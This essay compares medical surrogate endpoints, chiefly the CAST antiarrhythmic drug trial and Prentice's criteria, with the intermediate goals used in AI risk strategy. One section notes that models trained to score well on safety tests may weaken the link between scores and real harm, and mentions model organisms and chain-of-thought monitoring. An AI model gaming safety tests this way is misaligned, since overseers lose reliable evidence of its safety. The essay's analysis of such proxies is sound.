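# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials as a model for judging intermediate claims in AI strategy

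## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what would one be in AI strategy?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that doctors and patients care about. For example, researchers have often judged heart drugs by whether they lower cholesterol, which a blood test can show within weeks, because showing that a drug prevents heart attacks takes years and thousands of patients. Some of these substitutes have badly misled doctors, and statisticians have since developed methods for deciding when to trust one. People who try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on substitutes even more heavily, because the outcome they want to prevent has never happened. When a model does better in safety tests or a legislature passes a law, they must decide whether the danger has gone down.

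### Trials, endpoints and markers

In a randomised trial, investigators use chance to decide which patients get the treatment being tested and which get a placebo or the existing treatment. This makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. If one group later does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

An endpoint is an outcome that investigators measure in a trial. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself. In medicine this is death or illness, or more broadly what *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) calls "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". A marker is anything that researchers measure early because they think it is informative about the true endpoint, such as a blood test, a scan or a heart rhythm. A marker becomes a surrogate endpoint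 when researchers use it in place of the true endpoint to judge whether an intervention works.

Researchers use a surrogate mainly because the true endpoint is rare or far off, while the surrogate is frequent or near (Molenberghs 2022, *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). In an invented but realistic example, a drug cuts the share of patients who have a heart attack in a given year from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly 7.84 × (v₁ + v₂) / d² patients per arm, where d is the difference between the arms and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single patient's result in each. That comes to about 22,000 patients per arm if the trial counts heart attacks over one year, or about 4,200 if it follows everyone for five years. If the same drug lowers cholesterol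 by one standard deviation, which is about as much as patients ordinarily differ from one another, a trial that measures cholesterol needs only sixteen patients per arm.

As secondary reasons for using a surrogate, Molenberghs adds that measuring the true endpoint may be invasive or costly, and that other treatments patients take in the meantime can confound it. Surrogates are widely used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (2026), by a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, puts the share at about 60 percent over the past 20 years and warns that most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict real benefit.

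### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Statins lower LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and also reduce heart attacks. The drug Tredaptive lowered LDL too, and raised HDL, the "good" kind, but the *Health Journalism Glossary* recounts that a large trial found it did not prevent heart attacks, strokes or heart procedures. This result doesn't undermine cholesterol as a sign of who is at risk, but it shows that a drug can improve cholesterol levels without preventing heart attacks.

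So doctors may be able to use a marker to predict who will fall ill, but not whom a treatment will help, or whether it will help anyone. For example, nicotine-stained fingers are a fair predictor of lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains doesn't lower the risk.

DeMets and colleagues give a less obvious example from cancer medicine. Checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that free the immune system to attack tumours. Patients whose tumours shrink on these drugs live longer than patients whose tumours do not. This doesn't prove that shrinkage is a good surrogate for survival, though many oncologists have taken it as proof, because patients with milder disease might both respond better and live longer whatever drug they took. It is more informative to compare trials and see whether the drugs that shrink more tumours, relative to the control treatment, also extend life by more. DeMets and colleagues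 report that Ritchie and colleagues did this across 24 randomised trials and found a correlation of 0.57 (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.89), where 1 would be a perfect match. For another common surrogate, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the correlation was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81). These intervals are wide, so the relationship with survival could be fairly strong for either surrogate, or almost absent for the second.

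Ritchie and colleagues estimated what statisticians call a trial-level association, which is how well the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the true endpoint across many trials. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that this association is logically independent of how the marker and the outcome are related within each trial. The marker may carry all of the treatment's influence on the outcome in every trial, as the best-known formal criterion requires, while the size of the effect on the marker is no use in predicting whether the next treatment will help or harm. This can happen if the link between marker and outcome differs from one treatment to another. The marker can also predict treatment effects perfectly when the criterion fails in every trial.

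The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) defines a validated surrogate as one supported by a clear account of the mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. A surrogate is validated for a particular disease and class of treatment. DeMets and colleagues accept blood pressure as a surrogate in trials of blood-pressure drugs, but warn that a surrogate may fail for a new class of drug, or even for another drug in the same class, if that drug has unintended effects. When a surrogate has not been validated, they want decisive trials to measure the true endpoint, and they cite drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but tripled the death rate. They still see a use for unvalidated markers, which can show early on that a drug has some biological effect and is worth a larger trial.

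### Intermediate goals in AI strategy

AI strategy is the attempt to work out which actions by governments, companies or funders would make a catastrophe from AI less likely. The true endpoint is the catastrophe itself, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A cardiologist who distrusts a marker can wait and count heart attacks. AI strategists can't do the same, because the catastrophe would come too late for them to use the result, and they have no second world to serve as a control group.

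Strategists therefore aim at nearer goals. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines an intermediate goal as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific and actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a particular intervention. One example would be passing a law that requires companies to report accidents. The survey compares such goals to two from global health, cheaper malaria vaccines and better literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people with knowledge of the field and received 107 replies. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals and described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely. Like a poll of cardiologists, their answers record what informed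 people believe, but cannot substitute for evidence that reaching a goal helps.

The survey was a response to a problem that Luke Muehlhauser had described two years earlier, when he led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals "would clearly increase the odds of eventual good outcomes from transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth, or might leave too little time to prepare.

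Muehlhauser uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether success would be good or bad, which differs from doubting that one will succeed. In one of his examples, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it yields 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the grant also had a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units, at $100,000 each. A funder could easily approve the first grant and turn down the second, although both have the same chance of a good result.

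Opinion has since become only slightly firmer. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) lists a dozen policies that he tentatively expects to reduce risk, including licences for developing the most advanced models, mandatory safety testing and incident reporting. He cautions that any of them could prove harmful on balance in many ways. In a footnote, he says that a year earlier he weakly favoured subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research, but that he now weakly expects them to do net harm because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He adds that more analysis could change his mind again.

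*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), the funder's later account by Berger and Oehlsen, repeats Muehlhauser's questions from 2020. It reports wider agreement about the worst risks, but still finds "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about, among other things, how policies would affect them. Specialists also disagree about how large the risk is. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave estimates from 5 to 95 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were a selected group, and including people outside it would probably have extended the range below 5 percent.

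### Three markers and a drug trial

Arguments about AI strategy usually rest on intermediate claims, which are checkable statements about the near future that support a conclusion about strategy. One example is "The new training method will halve the rate of deception in tests." Even if this proves true, there is still the question of whether it means less danger, just as there is with whether a change in a surrogate endpoint means a benefit to patients. This question arises differently for three markers.

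| Case | Intervention | Marker | True endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Patients take a statin | LDL cholesterol falls | Heart attacks and deaths |
| Safety test | A developer changes how it trains a model | The model misbehaves less often in tests | AI catastrophe |
| Safety law | Advocates campaign for a law | The law passes | AI catastrophe |
| Delayed training run | Staff, critics or officials press a company to slow down | The company postpones training its next model | AI catastrophe |

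Safety tests come closest to drug trials, because a developer can run the same tests on a model before and after a change and compare the scores. How the scores relate to harm in the world is less certain. After reviewing 210 sets of safety tests, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve actual harm. Developers also train models to score well, which may weaken any link between scores and harm. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, makes the general point that a correlation between a metric and its target does not establish that the target will keep improving as people push the metric harder.

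The law and the delay fit the scheme less well. A falling cholesterol level is a change inside the patient, on the path to fewer heart attacks. A newly passed law is more like a prescription that the patient has collected but not yet taken. Officials still have to enforce the law, companies have to comply, and compliance has to reduce the danger. Supporters of California's SB 53, which Berger and Oehlsen mention among proposals to require safety practices of large AI developers, would count it as a success on the day it passed, before any of that could happen. The value of a delay similarly depends on what the company and its rivals do with the extra months. It also depends on timing for Muehlhauser, who thought in 2023 that being able to slow AI progress during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it immediately.

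### Who has made the comparison

There is already a small literature comparing the first of these markers with surrogate endpoints in medicine. The Surrogate Science Project, which aims to develop methods for judging proxies in any field, lists three surrogate problems in AI on its page. Developers use one language model to grade another's answers instead of paying people to do it. Safety researchers test remedies on "model organisms", models they have deliberately given a flaw, much as biologists test drugs on mice. They also use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as a guide to its internal computation.

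The statistical work is most developed where researchers can eventually measure the outcome, or something close to it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats the scores of a cheap automatic grader as a surrogate for more expensive, more trusted ratings. It calibrates the scores on a small sample of those ratings, then uses another small sample for each new system to check whether the calibration still holds. In the paper's experiment, the calibration held for several variants of a model but failed for one deliberately made unhelpful, and the check detected the failure. However, the trusted ratings came from a stronger AI model, so the experiment tested one proxy against a better one.

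Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses a harder outcome, which is how users behave when a company tries a change on a random share of them. Developers usually validate a test by showing that its grades match human grades, or that it ranks different models as people would. Neither result shows whether a change that raises the test score will also improve outcomes for users, which is the trial-level question from medicine. On 183 past interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, the link between changes in test score and changes in user behavior was weak despite precise measurement, and under Schultzberg's decision rule, all of them required a live experiment.

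Two other papers borrow from medicine more loosely. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) applies lessons about surrogate outcomes to tests of medical language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likens current safety evaluation to early drug approvals, when a lack of observed harm in small trials counted as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide.

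Very little writing seems to treat laws or delayed training runs in this way. Muehlhauser and Rethink Priorities describe recognisably the same difficulty in grantmaking terms, but they do not use the clinical methods, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolated from medicine. Those rows also lack the kind of data that the statistical work on AI evaluation depends on. Landesberg and Narayan could buy more ratings, and Schultzberg could look up what users did, but no one has a set of past AI catastrophes, both averted and not, to check a law against.

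## How did drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats come to raise mortality?

Heart doctors in the 1980s, unlike AI strategists, had many past deaths to learn from. They still gave encainide and flecainide to large numbers of people because the drugs corrected irregular heartbeats, a marker for the risk of death. When investigators later ran a randomised trial and counted deaths, patients on the drugs were dying more than twice as often as patients on placebo.

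### The reasoning behind the drugs

A heart attack starves part of the heart muscle of blood, and the damage can cause an abnormal rhythm, or arrhythmia. Many survivors have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Patients may not notice these beats, but a portable recorder can count them. DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that survivors with these beats had four times the mortality rate of those without them. According to the trial's registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15 percent of patients died in the year after a heart attack, about half of them suddenly and presumably from an arrhythmia.

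In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer, an official at the US National Institutes of Health, retraces doctors' reasoning. Extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors concluded that the drugs should prevent sudden death. But the extra beats might only have been a sign of a damaged heart. Even if they did cause deaths, the drugs might also have affected the heart in other ways.

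There were reasons for doubt before the trial. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 review of the existing trials that found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. It adds that companies, for commercial reasons, had not reported some trials that suggested lethal effects. But the published trials were easy to discount. Most were small, few had selected patients with frequent extra beats, and the doses may have been wrong. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides suppressing arrhythmias.

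The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide in April 1989, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Bristol-Myers, which made encainide, promoted it for mild cases over the FDA's objections. An FDA medical officer called the company's sales brochure "totally unbalanced and unacceptable", according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. The company made minor changes and continued the promotion.

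### How the trial worked

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study with about 500 patients. It confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and found no major toxicity, but it was too small to show whether they affected mortality. The institute then launched the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which enrolled its first patients in June 1987. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought the drugs so obviously worked that it would be unethical to give anyone a placebo.

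CAST tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. In the first phase, the run-in, every patient knowingly took one or more of the drugs while doctors looked for one that removed at least 80 percent of the patient's extra beats. The investigators excluded patients whose arrhythmia got worse or who could not tolerate the drugs. They then randomly assigned the rest either to the drug that had worked for them or to an identical-looking placebo. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 had been randomly assigned, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989).

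This design favored the drugs because it compared them with placebo only among people whose marker had already improved and who had come to no obvious harm.

The investigators also planned to test only for benefit, using a one-tailed test at the 0.05 level. Such a test puts the whole 5 percent allowance for a chance result on one side, so the drugs needed to beat placebo by only 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. With the 4,400 patients they wanted, the investigators would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths. DeMets and Friedman explain that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that a monitoring board was unlikely to let a trial continue until harm was proven.

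An independent board reviewed CAST's results as they came in. At its first meeting, three months before enrolment began, the board restored the 1.96 threshold for benefit and added a matching boundary for harm. Its members did not expect to need the harm boundary, which was advisory, so they could stop the trial before the results reached it or continue afterwards.

### How the board found the harm

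In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. The board had chosen not to know which was the placebo. If it had been Y, the drugs would have looked highly effective. The 22 deaths were only about 5 percent of the number expected by the end of the trial, so the board took no action and stayed blinded.

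Y was the active treatment. The figures had crossed the boundary for harm, but they were incomplete. With late reports included, the count would have been 10 against 22, which was still worrying but did not cross the boundary. DeMets and Friedman point out that if the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been in an awkward position when the evidence weakened.

The gap widened over the winter, and in March 1989 the board learned which group was taking the drugs. It asked staff to check the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. The results still held when the board met in April. Among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, 56 had died on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs when only 15 percent of the expected events had occurred.

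The final analysis covered 1,498 patients, whom the investigators had followed for ten months on average.

| Deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drug group had 63 deaths or cardiac arrests, and the placebo group had 26. Many accounts describe all of these as deaths, but doctors resuscitated 7 of the patients on the drugs and 1 on placebo, according to DeMets and Friedman, so 56 and 25 died. Counting both deaths and cardiac arrests, the rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo. The rate on the drugs was 2.4 times as high, or about one extra death or arrest for every 21 people treated. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.0001).

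Nonfatal problems were equally common in patients on the drugs and patients on placebo, including fainting, new heart failure or angina, further heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms. Ordinary check-ups therefore gave no warning. The investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people.

### What a doctor without a control group would have seen

Suppose a cardiologist in 1988 had 20 patients like those in CAST, all on encainide or flecainide. The recordings would show that the extra beats had largely gone. At the trial's rates, the doctor should expect 1.7 deaths or cardiac arrests in ten months, compared with 0.7 without the drugs. But with so few patients, about half of doctors in this position would, by chance, see no more than one such event.

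Even a doctor who kept careful records might have found nothing wrong. About 10 percent of the CAST patients on the drugs died within a year, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, which is within the 8 to 15 percent that doctors expected after a heart attack. Only about 5 percent of the placebo group died. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the placebo patients died of arrhythmia about as rarely as heart attack survivors in earlier trials who had no arrhythmia at all. The trial's planners had not foreseen this, and the board had to cut the number of sudden deaths it expected from 425 to 300. The drugs roughly doubled the death rate, but the higher rate looked normal because the patients were healthier than anyone had realised.

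The deaths were also hard to trace to the drugs. Doctors can often spot a drug that causes a rare and distinctive injury, but these patients died of what heart attack survivors usually die of. Arrhythmia accounted for 68 percent of deaths and cardiac arrests among patients on the drugs and 62 percent among those on placebo, so sorting the deaths by cause wouldn't have helped much. When a patient died suddenly, the doctor could reasonably conclude that the drug had failed to prevent the death, even though it might have caused it.

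Doctors knew that these drugs sometimes provoked arrhythmias, but they thought the risk was low in patients like these. The excess deaths in CAST were spread over the whole trial, which did not fit how doctors usually understood the side effect. A doctor who watched a patient closely for the first few days and saw the extra beats disappear would have been reassured too soon.

Pratt and Moye report that even the manufacturers' data on more than 3,000 patients gave no indication of the danger. In *Encainide*, Thomis (1990) went back to the Bristol-Myers database on that drug and looked at patients similar to those in CAST. Among those with a past heart attack, 10.2 percent had an event, apparently sudden death or cardiac arrest, within a year. This high rate might have raised suspicion if there had been a good benchmark to compare it with. But patients with many extra beats were already known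 to die more often, so the rate could also be explained by the illness itself.

Without a comparison group, doctors could mistake an inert drug for a dangerous one as easily as they could miss the harm a drug did. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues examined the 100 patients who took a placebo for a year in the pilot study and found that 19 percent died, developed heart failure or had some other serious event that a doctor could have blamed on a drug.

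Comparing patients whose extra beats disappeared with patients whose extra beats persisted would not have shown how the drugs affected mortality, for the same reason that tumour shrinkage misleads in cancer.

AI strategists are always in this doctor's position. If a safety law or a delay made a catastrophe more likely, the resulting incidents might well look like the dangers its supporters had warned about, and the supporters could take them as a reason for more such measures. This is an extrapolation from the medical case, but the same mistake is possible wherever an intervention's harm resembles the problem it was meant to solve and nobody can see what would have happened without it.

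### CAST-II and the uncontrolled fortnight

The board let the trial of moricizine continue. Few patients had taken it, the early results slightly favoured it, and it differed chemically from the other two drugs. The investigators redesigned the trial as CAST-II and looked for patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they required patients to have a weakened heart and to have had a heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier, and they allowed a higher dose.

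The most important change in CAST-II was to randomly assign patients to moricizine or placebo during the two-week run-in as well. In the first trial, everyone had taken an active drug during this phase, and the death rate had seemed higher than expected, but there was no placebo group to compare it with. By July 1991, there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine in the first two weeks of CAST-II and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped the trial. The final count was 17 among 665 patients on moricizine and 3 among 660 on placebo.

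Patients who survived the first two weeks and entered the main comparison fared about the same on moricizine as on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.40). If the investigators had kept the original run-in, they would probably have concluded that moricizine was useless rather than dangerous, because the early deaths would have happened before the comparison began.

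The first trial may have missed early deaths on encainide and flecainide in the same way. Nobody can now work out how many, so the published figures could understate the harm to a patient starting treatment.

### Why the drugs killed

The leading explanation involves ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle. Flecainide helps suppress abnormal beats by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the spread of the electrical impulse. But ischaemic muscle already conducts unevenly, and if a drug slows conduction further, the impulse may stall in one patch, travel round it and re-enter from the other side. It can then keep circulating, and the heart may quiver instead of pumping. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, consider this a coherent account of CAST, where many patients had not had the blood supply to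 their hearts restored.

Three kinds of evidence support this explanation. *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 1995) added together the sudden deaths, nonfatal heart attacks and cases of new or worsening angina in the CAST data. The totals were almost identical (131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo), but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs may therefore have made attacks fatal that patients would otherwise have survived, which would also explain why doctors saw no increase in nonfatal events. But Greenberg and colleagues did the analysis after the trial's result was known, and it can't prove that ischaemia set off the sudden deaths.

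Subgroup results are consistent with this. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a "non-Q-wave" heart attack, which tends to leave more living muscle short of blood, and by 1.7 in the others. In dog experiments described in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide provoked arrhythmias at ordinary treatment levels during acute ischaemia, but it took about twenty times that concentration to do so in dogs whose heart attacks had healed.

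Ischaemia probably doesn't explain all of the extra deaths. More patients on the drugs also died of other heart causes, mostly shock after a new heart attack, and flecainide is known to weaken the heart's contraction. In CAST-II, moricizine was more dangerous for patients taking diuretics, which led the investigators to suspect that it caused harm in a different way. The three drugs improved the same marker but may have killed patients in at least two ways. Other treatments have failed in comparable ways, which suggests that doctors cannot rely on predicting how a treatment will cause harm.

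The explanation also limits which patients the result applies to. Doctors still use flecainide for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers, in people without other heart disease. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, argue that guidelines wrongly extended the CAST warning to many patients unlike those in the trial. They may be right, but most of their evidence comes from comparisons of patients whose doctors chose the treatment, and they too call for randomised trials.

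### How many people died?

CAST established the risk for one kind of patient. It did not count deaths nationwide, and later estimates range from a few thousand to tens of thousands a year.

The best-known estimate comes from the writer Thomas Moore, whose book *Deadly Medicine* put deaths from antiarrhythmic drugs at more than 50,000 over two years. *Testing Treatments* repeats a larger estimate, that the drugs killed more Americans every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. About 47,000 Americans died in action in that war, so this estimate is nearly double Moore's annual rate.

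A rough calculation suggests that encainide and flecainide alone could not have caused Moore's figure of 25,000 deaths a year. In CAST they caused about 5 extra deaths per 100 patients in a year. If all 200,000 users had faced the same risk, the drugs would have killed about 10,000 people a year. Many users had never had a heart attack or were taking the drugs for other rhythm problems. If only a quarter of users resembled CAST patients and the rest came to no harm, the figure would fall to 2,500. For 25,000 deaths a year, 500,000 people would have had to face the CAST level of risk, so older antiarrhythmic drugs, which CAST did not test, would have had to be about as deadly.

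Pink Sheet reports that Ted Weiss, a congressman who held a hearing on the drugs, cited a much lower estimate, that up to 3,000 patients without life-threatening arrhythmias had died while taking them. The estimate was based on an informal survey of cardiologists, who could not tell which of their patients would have lived without the drugs. It is probably a coincidence that this estimate is close to the lower result above.

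Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested Moore's claim in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide* by comparing national death rates from coronary disease with drug sales between 1982 and 1991. Death rates fell in a straight line throughout, and the trend did not change when sales of the new drugs rose or when they dropped by 75 percent after CAST. The researchers concluded that the data easily ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

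This is good evidence against a huge death toll from the new drugs. It is weaker evidence about antiarrhythmic drugs in general, because total sales did not grow when the new ones arrived. If patients were switching from equally harmful older drugs, national death rates would not have changed. The method also assumes that deaths would otherwise have kept falling in a straight line, and it could easily miss an excess of two or three thousand. The team was not disinterested either. Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* shows that Craig Pratt, one of its members, had chaired the FDA's advisory committee on heart drugs in 1989. A toll in the low thousands a year from encainide and flecainide seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

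## What must be true for a marker to stand in for the outcome?

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) argued that researchers should call a marker a surrogate only if it gives "unambiguous information" about how treatments affect the true endpoint. This test is stricter than requiring the marker to correlate with that endpoint.

### Prentice's definition

A statistical test usually starts from the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect, and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. Under Prentice's definition, a marker is a surrogate if a test for no effect on the marker is also a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. So when the true endpoint is death, a treatment must change the marker if and only if it changes the death rate.

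A marker can be misleading in either direction. Tredaptive improved cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. Molenberghs cites an opposite case, a trial of gamma interferon in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug cut the rate of serious infections to about a third but did not improve the killing of bacteria, which was the marker, so anyone who relied on the marker would have rejected a good drug.

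Whether a marker qualifies depends on the treatment. Prentice suggests that smoking could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a drug meant to prevent the cancer. Prentice's definition also doesn't require the marker to show the size of the effect on the true endpoint. Prentice considered requiring this, but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

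### The four criteria

Prentice turned the definition into two conditions that researchers can check against data, plus a restriction. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) present these as the four criteria that later studies often use. In their notation, Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. f(T) describes how likely each outcome is, and f(T ∣ Z) describes how likely it is given the treatment.

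An invented trial illustrates the criteria. The marker is good in 40 percent of untreated patients and 80 percent of treated ones. In both arms, 10 percent of patients with a good marker die, as do 30 percent of those with a bad one. Among 1,000 untreated patients, 40 of the 400 with a good marker die and 180 of the 600 with a bad one, for a total of 220 deaths. Among 1,000 treated patients, 80 of the 800 with a good marker die and 60 of the 200 with a bad one, for a total of 140.

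| Criterion | In symbols | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The treatment affects the true endpoint | f(T ∣ Z) ≠ f(T) | Deaths fall from 22 to 14 percent |
| 2. The treatment affects the marker | f(S ∣ Z) ≠ f(S) | Good markers rise from 40 to 80 percent |
| 3. The marker predicts the true endpoint | f(T ∣ S) ≠ f(T) | Risk is 10 percent with a good marker, 30 with a bad one |
| 4. Once the marker is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the true endpoint | f(T ∣ S, Z) = f(T ∣ S) | Those risks are the same in both arms |

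The fourth criterion carries the weight, because the death rate in either arm is a sum over the values of the marker:

f(T ∣ Z) = Σ f(T ∣ S, Z) × f(S ∣ Z)

A treatment can change this sum by changing how many patients have each marker value (the second factor) or the risk among patients with the same marker value (the first factor). The fourth criterion rules out a change in the first factor, so any effect on deaths has to show up in the marker. In the invented trial, the treatment gives a good marker to an extra 40 percent of patients, and patients with a good marker have a risk of death 20 percentage points lower. Multiplying the two gives 8 percentage points, which is the whole fall in deaths.

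Without the fourth criterion, a sign of illness could easily pass for a surrogate. Suppose a different drug also raises the share of good markers from 40 to 80 percent, but changes only the marker, as scrubbing removes nicotine stains. Nobody's risk changes, so 22 percent die in both arms. The second and third criteria still hold, but the fourth fails because the 800 treated patients with a good marker now include 400 whose risk is still 30 percent. The average risk among those 800 is therefore 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for untreated patients with a good marker.

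The fourth criterion also addresses a gap in the definition, because the definition covers only whether a treatment has an effect, not whether the effect is good. The drugs in CAST affected both extra beats and deaths, so the trial doesn't contradict the definition taken literally. But suppose a marker has only two values, the good value is associated with survival, and the fourth criterion holds. Then a treatment that gives more patients the good value must reduce deaths. Deaths rose in CAST, so suppression of extra beats cannot have met the fourth criterion there.

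This guarantee doesn't extend to markers with three or more values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a case in which the risk of a bad outcome is 20, 50 or 80 percent depending on the marker, regardless of treatment. The treatment moves patients from the middle group into the other two, changing the groups' shares from 10, 60 and 30 percent to 30, 20 and 50 percent. Despite this large change in the marker, 56 percent of patients have a bad outcome in each arm. Prentice's restriction rules out such exact cancellation. Prentice thought this assumption would usually be harmless but wanted researchers to justify it.

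### How often could a marker capture everything?

Prentice considered breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted a quicker endpoint than death from the disease. One candidate was a diagnosis of advanced cancer. The fourth criterion requires that women without such a diagnosis have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they were screened. In practice, "advanced" has to be defined broadly enough to include nearly every cancer that might kill. The same must hold for women with an advanced cancer, so the definition also has to be narrow enough that earlier detection no longer makes a difference, and it is not obvious that any definition could meet both requirements.

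Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding many markers that would qualify, and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The programme it tested produced important improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit, and may never make up for the earlier damage. Two people with the same blood pressure today can therefore face different risks if one of them had higher blood pressure until recent treatment.

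Later writers have mostly agreed. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls full capture "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The 2024 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Validating a surrogate this way is also circular. Researchers need data on the true endpoint to check the third and fourth criteria, and the first requires them to show that the treatment changed that endpoint. Buyse and Molenberghs remark that the reason for having a surrogate is to avoid that test. A marker that passes may still be useful for the next treatment, and Prentice thought that evidence from one screening programme might carry over to similar ones. But researchers must first have measured the true endpoint, such as deaths, at least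 once, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe.

### Absence of evidence for a remaining effect

Even with data on the true endpoint, the fourth criterion is hard to establish. Researchers usually adjust for the marker, which roughly means comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value, and test whether the treatment still affects the outcome. If the remaining effect is statistically significant, the marker fails. If it is not, the marker may capture the treatment's whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest. A bad marker is therefore more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one.

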